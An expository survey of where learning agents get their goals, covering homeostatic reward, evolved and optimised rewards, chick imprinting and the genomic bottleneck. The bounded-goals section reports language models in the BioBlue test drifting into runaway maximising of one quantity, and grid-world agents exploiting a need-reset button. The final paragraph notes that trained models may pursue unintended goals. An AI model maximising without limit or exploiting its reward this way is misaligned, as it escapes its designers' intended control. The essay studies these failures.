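|---|---|---|
| Interface | Senses its internal state, outside cues and the taste of food, and chooses among a few actions | Senses its posture, the distance to food and two nutrient levels, and sets the force at eight joints |
| Learning rule | Adjusts the value of an action by the gap between expected and actual reward | Makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, in small steps |
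| Inductive bias | Takes taste as a guide to what food will do to the body | The structure of its neural networks |
| Standard of evaluation | The drive function, with its set points, and a discount factor | Reduction in the squared distance from two set points, minus small penalties for tilting and effort |

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues present homeostasis as the only source of motivation in theories of this kind, but they added the penalties for tilting and effort to make training easier. So even here, the designers supplied some standards other than set points for internal needs.

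### Knowing about another's hunger and caring about it

An agent rewarded only for its own balance has no direct reason to help others. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied what has to change for such an agent to help. Their simplest experiment has two agents, each with high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

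The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor, running each 20 times. The first was rewarded only for its own balance. The second had the same reward but could also observe the Partner's energy. In the third, half of the Partner's drive was added to the Possessor's own, but the Possessor couldn't observe the Partner. The fourth had both the added drive and the ability to observe the Partner's energy.

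The Possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. If it passes food, it goes without, and there is a one in ten chance that its drive rises by nearly 3. An uncoupled Possessor gains nothing from passing food, so it should always eat. For a coupled Possessor, feeding a hungry Partner lowers its own drive by about 1.5, which easily outweighs the risk.

Among the trained agents, observing the Partner's hunger made almost no difference by itself, and the Partner soon starved. The coupled Possessors kept both agents alive. Those that could not observe the Partner passed food constantly, while those that could observe it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

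In a second experiment, the Possessor had to carry food across a row of five squares and could judge the Partner's state only from its expression. Both agents turned internal states into expressions in the same way, so the Possessor could learn to infer the Partner's state by studying how its own states were expressed. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average. The ranges cover two ways of giving the Possessor the information.

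| What the Possessor had | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the Partner | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| The Partner's drive added to its own | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

Yoshida and Man did not expect coupling to help so much when the Possessor had not learned to read expressions. They did not see this effect in the simpler experiment, where energy was only high or low, so they suggest it may arise because energy varied continuously in this one.

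The main result follows almost directly from the reward, as the researchers' own analysis of the first experiment shows. It still clearly illustrates the difference between an interface and a standard of evaluation. Information about the Partner let the Possessor take more into account, but only the coupling made the Partner's hunger count as bad. Yoshida and Man (2024) concluded in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, that helping requires some motivation beyond each individual's own homeostasis. The researchers supplied that motivation and set its weight at one half.

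### Can bodily needs supply every purpose?

The theory takes the set points as given and explains what makes food rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that natural selection fixes the set points and the shape of the drive function, so that drive measures how unlikely a bodily state is for a member of the species. They also acknowledge that survival is a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

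Some biologists doubt that bodies contain set points. On the "settling point" view, a quantity such as body weight is stable only because opposing processes balance there, as a lake's level is stable when inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always describe such a system with an energy function whose minimum is at the settling point, and call that function the drive. This is mathematically valid, but the same reasoning would also give the lake a set point. Showing that an animal uses a set point as a standard would require evidence that deviations from it change what the animal learns.

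People also pursue things their bodies don't need. The theory can explain some of these pursuits through learning, because whatever reliably leads to food or warmth gains value of its own. That could explain why people want money for groceries, but not why a very rich person wants more of it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin report a proposal that people set themselves financial targets, which work like set points. They also point to recent evidence that the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hunger and thirst, has circuits that control social contact in a similar way.

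The social case is more persuasive because the need for company can behave like hunger, growing in isolation and fading with contact. But the theory no longer rules anything out if theorists can add a set point for any activity people pursue, such as chess. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin said that the theory did not yet cover social rewards or the appeal of novelty. The claim that all goals come from bodily needs remains unproven, and the bonus for rich food and the coupling between agents both count against it.

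### Are bounded goals safer?

Some AI safety researchers see set points as a way to avoid dangerous extremes. A machine told to keep a hundred paperclips in stock has a reason to stop making them once it has a hundred, unlike one told to make as many as possible. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, summarises Pihlakas's argument that several bounded goals are safer than one open-ended goal. Too much of anything counts as a failure, so the agent has less to gain from extreme actions, and it can't make up for neglecting one need by oversupplying another.

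The drive function supports part of this argument. Because the rewards telescope, an agent's total reward can never exceed its starting drive. But this limit does not by itself restrict how far the agent will go to secure the reward, since the agent also gains from preventing future deviations, and a large enough store of food prevents many of them.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded goals when told to. At each of 100 steps, a model read how far one or two quantities were from their targets and chose how much to consume, while the quantities also changed at random. The model also received a score that fell if a quantity was too high or too low. They ran ten trials of each task with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024.

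The models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but with two they often did well at first and then began to increase one of them without limit. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25, and was consuming 325 by step 99. It finished 10,978 units above the target for that quantity and 3 above the target for the other. The researchers suggest that the models may fall back on maximising, or may imitate their own recent answers. The steady increases of five fit the second explanation well, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. It also tested how already trained models followed instructions, not how agents behave when trained from the start on a bounded reward.

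Engineers who want a homeostatic agent to do useful work usually have to combine its internal reward with a reward for the task. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for internal imbalance from the task reward, so that success at the task may not make up for serious damage. Subtraction alone does not guarantee this, since a task reward of 10 outweighs a penalty of 5.

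In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) examined another weakness of the combination. Agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They received up to 1 point for finishing, and a homeostatic reward for satisfying three invented needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The starting drive was 0.75, so agents could earn at most that much from the needs. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

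The best policy uses this button once or twice and still reaches the goal. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, it earns at least 1.46 points, while any policy that abandons the task earns at most 0.75. Yet only 2 of 80 agents trained with the button learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 trained without it. In a second game, the figures were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

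The agents that failed behaved almost at random, so this was not the runaway behaviour that Pihlakas's argument is meant to prevent. But it shows that a capped reward can still be exploited even when there is little to gain. The cap limited the reward from the button but did not stop the button from disrupting learning. With a penalty of 0.1 points per press, the agents solved the task in every run, while with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 agents solved it.

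## Reward signals found by simulated evolution

Homeostatic theories take an animal's set points as given and leave natural selection to explain them. Selection depends only on how many descendants an animal leaves, so the economists Samuelson and Swinkels asked why people want anything other than descendants. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes how this question helped inspire experiments in which a computer searches for the reward that makes a learner most successful by a separate measure. An earlier simulation had used evolution to search for rewards.

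### Creatures that inherit their evaluations

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman put simulated creatures into a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees to hide in. Each creature has two small neural networks. The *action network* turns what the creature senses into a move, and the *evaluation network* turns the same inputs into a score for how good the situation is. If the score rises after a move, the creature becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely.

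Offspring inherit both networks, with mutations. Learning changes the action network during a creature's life, but not the evaluation network. Nobody specified that plants are good or that carnivores are bad. A creature whose evaluation network rated being near carnivores highly would train itself to approach them, and would probably die before it had offspring. As in the homeostatic theory, the reward is a change in an internal quantity, but here selection determines what that quantity measures.

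Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they published no averages or statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world, choosing their own values for settings the original paper left out. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times, ending each run when the population died out or reached 2,000 steps. They also tested creatures that had short lists of adjustable if-then rules in place of both networks.

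| Population | Average survival with networks (steps) | Average survival with rules (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps, and creatures with fixed random networks lasted 905. Networks that evolved but could not learn did worse than the fixed networks, perhaps because 2,000 steps allow too few generations for selection to work. Learning alone added 110 steps to the fixed networks' average, even though selection had not shaped the evaluations those creatures learned from. Inheritance added another 61 steps, but the inherited evaluations may not account for all of that gain, since offspring also inherit the action network's starting weights. Replacing networks with rules added 202 steps for populations that both learned and evolved, so in this world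 a better inductive bias helped more than an evolved standard of evaluation.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into a well-defined search. It requires a learner, a set *R* of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function *F* that gives a score to *h*, the record of the learner's whole life. The optimal reward function is

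*r*ₒₚₜ = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], over all *r* in *R*

Here "arg max" means the *r* that makes the expression largest, and E is the average over randomly chosen environments and the chance events of each life. To score one candidate reward, the computer puts a new learner into a random environment, trains it on that reward for a lifetime, and records its fitness. It repeats this in many environments, averages the scores, and moves on to the next candidate. The learner receives only the reward, not the fitness score.

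One candidate in *R* sets reward equal to fitness. The optimal reward can't do worse than this one, because the search includes this candidate. The question is whether any other candidate does better.

### A reward for water when only food counts

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. In each environment, one corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners differ between environments. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness increases by one for each step the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not increase it directly.

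The agent learned by *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The situation was the agent's location and whether it was hungry or thirsty.

A reward function in this experiment is just four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 such functions over lives of 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

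| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. Its penalty for thirst is 0.04, the value that gave the highest fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Larger penalties kept the agent better supplied with water, but it spent so much time drinking that it ate less. The surprising 1.0 in the bottom row applies only when thirst returns just as the agent eats.

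An agent rewarded only for eating could discover that water is useful, but it would have to drink, get back to the food before thirst returns, and eat. It would have to do this often enough for the value of eating to spread back through its estimates to drinking. If an untrained agent takes 50 steps to wander from the water to the food, the chance that it can still eat when it arrives is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

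The outer search could build the value of water into the reward because water is useful in every environment, but each agent had to learn where the water was because its location changes.

In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes, and the agent could eat it only in the step after opening one. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions searched, the best gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just opened and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning about the boxes then. If the food had never appeared, the agents that opened boxes would have spent their whole lives doing something that didn't affect their fitness.

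Psychologists might describe the box-opening as play. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that a reward for play and a reward for eating differ only in how directly the activity leads to reproductive success. Their results depend on careful design. They chose how quickly the boxes closed so that moving between the two would be better than waiting at one, and they allowed the reward to depend on the state of the boxes. A search can find only rewards that are among its candidates, and someone has to choose those candidates, much as evolution needs a starting bias.

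### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked when a designer should give an agent a goal different from the designer's own. They proposed that the reason to do so is always some limit on the agent, such as how far ahead it can plan, what it can remember, or how well it can model its world.

The main test world has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible. In the first experiment, the agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it plans three steps ahead and the worm is six moves away, every plan it considers yields zero reward, so it moves at random.

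The researchers searched for the best combination of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the agent had not done recently. The second reward is 1 − 1/*c* for an action that the agent last took in the same situation *c* steps ago, so repeating an action after one step gives 0 and repeating it after ten steps gives 0.9. An agent with this reward explores the corridors systematically even when it can't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

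The added reward helped at every planning depth from one to seven steps. In some cases, it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. An agent with a depth of zero does not plan and acts randomly whatever its reward. At a depth of eight or more, the agent can plan all the way to a worm from anywhere in the world, so no other reward improves on the plain reward for eating.

Unlimited planning is not enough if the agent has some other limit. In the second experiment, the agent could plan any distance ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on the same square and did not remember which corridors it had already checked.

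| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Planner rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Agent that moves at random | 60 |
| Planner with the best reward found | 745 |
| Planner that also keeps track of where it has looked | 1,153 |

The planner rewarded only for eating did far worse than chance. Its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before, and the planner got stuck. The best reward gave the recency term almost seven times as much weight as eating. This reward kept the agent moving, although it did not correct the model.

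A reward that makes up for a learner's weakness can also work in other environments where the same weakness matters. In one world, the agent's sensor could not distinguish two squares inside a dark room, and the best reward included a penalty for visiting places that the agent's model predicted badly. Sorg and colleagues then tested this reward in a world where a large fan, whose effect the agent also modelled badly, blew the agent away from the food. With this reward, the agent ate 782 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 335 for an agent rewarded only for eating and 806 for one whose reward they had optimised for that world.

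The researchers conjecture that an agent with no limits never benefits from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Such an agent already behaves in whatever way scores best on the designer's measure, so a different reward could not improve its behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels, quoted by Singh and colleagues, make a similar claim about evolution. They argue that an agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also values things like food and sex.

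The experiments show that the effect exists, but not how large it is in realistic settings. Sorg and colleagues designed most of the worlds themselves and chose reward terms they expected to offset the limits they had imposed. Their last experiment is more independent because it uses a standard problem, in which an agent must swing a two-jointed arm until its tip passes a certain height. Adding a reward for the height of the tip sped up learning except when the agent's representation of the arm was at its coarsest.

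Trying every candidate also becomes impractical when a reward has more than a few adjustable parts. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that instead improves the reward in small steps while the agent runs. The designer's goal still determines which changes count as improvements.

### Searching for the learning rule

The learner in these experiments used a human-designed learning rule. More recent work keeps the reward fixed and searches for the rule instead. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody knew whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions, which estimate future reward. A Google DeepMind team has since used a search to find a rule, called DiscoRL, that matches or beats the best human-designed rules on several difficult benchmarks.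 The team published the work in *Nature*, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises it on the project's website.

A DiscoRL agent chooses actions and makes predictions, some of which have no predefined meaning. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes the agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss function that the agent learns to reduce. The meta-network starts out random, so agents learn nothing useful from it at first. The search runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment, all learning from the same meta-network. It then calculates how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and makes the changes that improve performance.

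The team first ran this search on 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule also worked on two other collections of environments not used in the search. A second rule, found by adding those collections to the search, worked in further games such as NetHack and Sokoban. Some of the predictions that had no assigned meaning came to signal upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

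Although a loss function is normally a standard of evaluation, the loss in this case is part of the agents' learning rule rather than their goal. The meta-network computes it partly from the rewards that the games supply, and the search keeps changes to the meta-network only if they improve performance in those games. The loss is therefore a means of learning to get more reward. If someone reversed the sign of a game's score, the same procedure would look for rules that teach agents to lose.

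| Built-in part | Ackley and Littman's creatures | Hungry-thirsty agent | DiscoRL agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Fixed: senses nearby objects and its own condition, and moves | Fixed: senses location, hunger and thirst, and can move, eat or drink | Fixed: the observations and actions of each environment |
| Learning rule | Fixed: favour moves that raise the evaluation | Fixed: Q-learning, with settings tuned by the researchers | Found by the search: the meta-network |
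| Inductive bias | Fixed form of network, with evolved starting weights | Fixed: a separate estimate for every situation and action | Fixed form of network, plus any preferences in the discovered rule |
| Standard of evaluation | Evolved: the evaluation network | Found by the search: four reward values | Fixed: the rewards of each environment |
| What the outer process favours | Creatures that survive and reproduce | Steps without hunger | Performance across the training environments |

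Language models can now carry out this kind of search too. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares several search methods and concludes that many systems would benefit from including a language model. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose and revise programs, to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information. People again decided what counted as a better algorithm. The new algorithms beat the best existing ones, and one was an unfamiliar form of *regret minimisation*, a family of methods that adjust a player's strategy according to how much better its other choices would have done.

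### Evolution without an objective

Ackley and Littman's world differs from the others in the table because no formula calculates fitness. Creatures die when they run out of energy and reproduce when they have enough. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* reports on a project by Aaron Walsman and his team that also removes the learning signal. Agents with small neural networks live in grid worlds containing resources, obstacles and other agents. They never learn during their lives, and only mutation changes them from one generation to the next.

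Such a population can adapt even though its members receive no reward and nobody scores them. This limits the regress argument, which holds that choosing a standard requires already having one. The argument applies to Singh, Lewis and Barto's search, which needed a fitness function to rank 3,240 rewards. It does not apply in the same way to evolution, because evolution doesn't choose anything. The evaluations carried by creatures that leave more offspring become more common. A learner's standard of evaluation can therefore come from a process that has no standard, although the learner did not choose it.

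## Newborn chicks and the human brain: what genes can specify

Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures inherited every connection in their evaluation networks. An animal with a large brain can't, because its genome is far too small to list them all. Anything evolution builds into a chicken or a person has to fit into a much shorter set of instructions for growing a brain. Experiments on newborn chicks can show what those instructions contain, because chicks can walk on their first day and experimenters can control everything they have seen.

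### A preference for heads

Chicks and ducklings learn to recognise and follow a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching, usually their mother. Biologists call this *filial imprinting*. Chicks will also imprint on a plastic cylinder or a red box. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* recounts that Douglas Spalding described imprinting before Konrad Lorenz made it famous.

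Newly hatched chicks are drawn to some objects more than others. In 1988 Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn tested chicks that had lived in darkness since hatching. The chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a box covered with small scraps of hen in random order. They showed no preference between the stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box, so Johnson and Horn concluded that the head and neck attracted them.

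A lack of preference is weak evidence. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) tested the idea more directly in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*. They hatched chicks in the dark and played them music there a day later. After another day, they put each chick in a running wheel between two slowly turning stuffed animals, and a counter recorded how far it ran towards each over 30 minutes. A 0.5 share of the distance run towards each means no preference.

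| Animal with its head visible | Alternative | Chicks | Average share of running towards the visible head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | Scraps of hen on a box | 12 | 0.63 |
| Chick | Scraps of chick | 10 | 0.60 |
| Duck with its wings covered | Duck with its head covered | 11 | 0.66 |
| Polecat with its trunk covered | Polecat with its head covered | 14 | 0.50 |

The ducks provide the best evidence because they differed mainly in which part was hidden. The polecat result is harder to interpret, because the preference may not extend to mammals, or fear of a predator may have cancelled it.

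The music contained no information about hens, but chicks need some such stimulation to develop the preference. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, explains that it does not appear in chicks left quietly in a dark incubator, although handling them is enough to trigger it. An unlearned trait can therefore depend on experience.

Later experiments traced the attraction to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) describes recordings from the brains of young chicks that had never seen a face. Some neurons responded strongly to a simple face-like pattern and much less when it was upside down or asymmetric. Human newborns also prefer to look at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth, in some studies within minutes of birth. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*,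 newly hatched chicks also approached points of light that moved like a walking animal, even when the animal was a cat.

### From any head to one particular hen

This preference is too crude to pick out a chick's mother, so the chick has to learn what she looks like. According to McCabe, 15 minutes with a rotating, lit-up box is enough to create a preference for it that lasts at least two days. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed fowl, chicks can tell it from another with similar plumage. Early in learning, they briefly prefer things that look slightly different from the object they are learning about, which may lead a chick to look at its mother from several sides.

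The *two-process theory* of imprinting holds that the inborn preference brings the chick close to a suitable animal, and a separate learning process then records the animal's features. Brain lesions support this division. Chicks cannot imprint if surgeons first remove a forebrain region called the IMM. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes a survey of experiments in which damage to this region eliminated learned preferences for boxes and cylinders but only partly eliminated preferences for a stuffed fowl. A neurotoxin that impairs imprinting leaves the inborn preference intact. The two processes normally work together, and *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks imprint more strongly on things they were already inclined to approach.

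A chick that has imprinted on a red box tries to stay near it, although nothing in its genes refers to red boxes. The genes provide a process that makes familiar things attractive, and experience determines which things become familiar. Learners can therefore acquire new goals, though in this case they do so through an innate process.

Imprinting also requires an inductive bias, because one object fits many descriptions. In one experiment, ducklings imprinted on a pair of objects with either the same shape or different shapes. When they later chose between two new pairs, they preferred the one with the familiar relation. They had generalised from the relation between the objects, although they could have attended only to the particular shapes.

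### Raising neural networks in a chick's world

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raises chicks in white chambers where the only objects are images on screens. In one experiment, 35 chicks spent their first week with a single object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this object appeared on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the opposite wall. The familiar object was shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks tended to stay near it, even when its image differed more, pixel by pixel, from the images they had seen in the first week than the unfamiliar object's image did.

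This could suggest that chicks hatch with some knowledge of how objects look from other sides. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether a network without such knowledge could learn the task from the same surroundings. They moved a camera around a virtual copy of the chamber and trained networks on the unlabelled images. They then froze each network and tested whether a simple classifier could use its output to tell the two objects apart from new angles, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

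| Convolutional network | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The larger networks did well even before training, so their architecture provided much of what the task required. The 4-layer network started close to chance and learned by treating images close together in time as similar, while the other two learned from altered copies of single images. Transformers, which have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, also learned the task.

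Unlike the chicks, the classifier received labelled pictures of both objects. The researchers therefore added a test without labels, which measured how accurately each network could reconstruct each object. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers reconstructed the familiar object more accurately.

These networks also did not have to act. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) placed artificial agents in the virtual chamber and trained them with an intrinsic reward. The agents came to prefer their object, as chicks do, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles. Learning to see from a camera's images is evidently easier than learning to see and behave at the same time.

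In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether networks group new objects by shape or by colour. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a chamber with one object, all but the smallest transformers grouped them by shape. Transformers failed to learn this when the researchers shuffled the images, and mostly failed when the camera jumped from place to place or never turned. Convolutional networks learned to group by shape in every condition except the shuffled one, so their stronger built-in bias made up for poorer experience.

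In a separate test on video from cameras worn by adults, the transformers grouped objects by colour unless the training procedure randomly changed or removed the images' colours. An artificial retina that detected colour only near the centre of its view worked as a substitute for this procedure. Pandey and his colleagues conclude that shape perception needs no innate knowledge of shape, but their results also show that an interface such as this retina can contribute an inductive bias. The retina was modelled on a human one, in which rods, which do not detect colour, far outnumber cones, which do. A chicken's retina has more cones than rods, so this explanation may not apply to chicks.

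Another experiment from the laboratory supports the nativists. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a world where objects jumped to another place while out of sight (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*). The chicks saw thousands of these jumps and no normal disappearances, yet they behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they were. A network that only fits its experience should have learned to expect the jumps.

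The experiments suggest that some abilities need more built in than others. General learning is enough for recognising an object from new angles, although this doesn't prove that chicks learn it the same way. Chicks still need suitable experience, because in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, those raised with line drawings of objects failed to recognise them. The expectation that hidden objects persist seems to be present before a chick first sees anything, and experience does not easily overturn it.

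Even that expectation might come from a kind of learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina during development and help shape the visual system. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the laboratory's comparison to this period. If patterns generated inside the body train the brain, genes can build in a bias by supplying the training data.

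### A genome too small to list the wiring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the *genomic bottleneck*. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the human genome at about 3.2 billion base pairs and the brain at about 86 billion neurons. A base pair can take four forms, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, listing only where each one ends would take 3,700 trillion bits, almost 600,000 times the genome's capacity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at a factor of at least a million.

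The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, few enough that its genome of 100 million base pairs could easily list every one. A large brain has too many connections to list, so genes have to specify rules that apply to many at once, such as "cells of this type connect to cells of that type".

In a 2024 paper, Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much such rules could achieve. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a larger one. Suppose the larger network has two layers of 1,000 neurons, and every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the other, making a million connections. Each neuron gets a 10-bit label. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. If it has 50 internal units, it needs only about 1,050 connections of its own, roughly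 a thousandth as many. Training adjusts the small network until the large one it generates performs well.

Shuvaev and his colleagues compressed standard networks by several orders of magnitude in this way. Before any training, the generated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, they were also better at learning related tasks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that generated networks matched directly trained ones on two memory and logic tasks and had far more compressible connections.

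The bottleneck is itself an inductive bias, because most possible wiring diagrams have no short description, so a genome cannot produce them. But it limits only how much genes can specify. A detector for two dark blobs above a third takes little information to specify, and an expectation that objects persist might not take much either. The size of the genome is therefore evidence against detailed innate knowledge of thousands of things, but not against a few useful expectations.

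### A learning brain steered by innate drives

In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain has two parts with different roles. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless early in life and improves through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and drives.

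A system that learns from scratch can still have built-in assumptions. Byrnes grants the Learning Subsystem innate learning algorithms and an innate architecture, and by Byrnes's definition a convolutional network with random starting weights learns from scratch. Byrnes denies, however, that the cortex starts with useful content. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the cortex to an untrained network that could as easily learn to drive a car as to produce language.

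The Steering Subsystem supplies the reward signals that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives like these.

| Built-in part | Newly hatched chick | Network in the virtual chamber | Human brain, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
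| Interface | Its senses, and a body that can soon walk | Images from a moving camera, with no control over the camera | The senses and muscles |
| Learning rule | Familiar objects become attractive during the first days | Connections change to reduce a loss | Innate learning algorithms in the cortex and other regions |
| Inductive bias | Ready responses to faces and animal movement, and an expectation that hidden objects persist | In the time-based networks, images close together in time are similar; convolutional ones also relate neighbouring pixels | The architecture and settings of the learning regions |
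| Standard of evaluation | Being near head-like shapes, and later near the familiar object | A loss that depends on how it represents images | Drives from the hypothalamus and brainstem |

The chick fits this division fairly well. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* reports that damage to several forebrain regions impaired chicks' visual learning but did not affect their inborn preference for their own species. A monkey study that Kobylkov and Vallortigara discuss provides some support too. Monkeys that had never seen faces did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to them.

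Other findings are less favourable. Brain recordings from babies one to four days old suggest that some responses to faces come from the cortex. The face-selective neurons in chicks were also in a higher region of the forebrain. These regions could be receiving the output of a detector elsewhere, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest it may be in the amygdala. But Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem, so an innate face detector there would mean that the boundary is in the wrong place.

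### Rewarding a concept that has no fixed location

If the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't easily make people care about anything they have to learn to recognise. Alex Turner, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the problem to finding the concept "tree" inside a trained neural network. The concept depends on connections formed during training, and nobody could have predicted where they would be. A person's concept of death probably has no predictable location in the brain either, so Turner infers that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.

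"Friend" raises the same problem. A gene cannot contain an instruction to reward activity in the neurons that represent a particular friend, because no neurons represent that friend until the two people have met. Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of connecting an internal signal to the thing in the world it is supposed to represent.

An innate detector could solve part of the problem by training a learned one. Suppose a chick's innate detector responds to 90 of every 100 glimpses of its mother and 5 of every 100 glimpses of other things. Another part of the brain learns to predict whether the detector will respond, using everything the chick has learned to perceive. If the chick can tell its mother from other things, the best prediction is 0.9 when it sees her and 0.05 when it sees something else. A cut-off anywhere between these values identifies the mother every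 time, including the 10 glimpses in 100 that the innate detector misses.

The learned detector can also use information that the innate one cannot. It may respond to the mother's voice or, in people, to the thought of someone. If the brain treats the learned detector's output as a reward, the animal values something that its genes did not specify. The genes needed to specify only the crude innate detector and the connection that lets it train the learned one.

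This mechanism answers the strongest version of Turner's argument, because genes can select a concept without encoding its location. They may still select the wrong one, since the learned detector responds to whatever best predicts the innate signal, which could be something other than a mother. Similarly, a trained language model may pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Friendship is harder to explain than imprinting. Faces, voices and touch could train a concept of a person whose company is pleasant, but none of them directly indicates whether an absent friend is doing well, and why people care about that remains unexplained.

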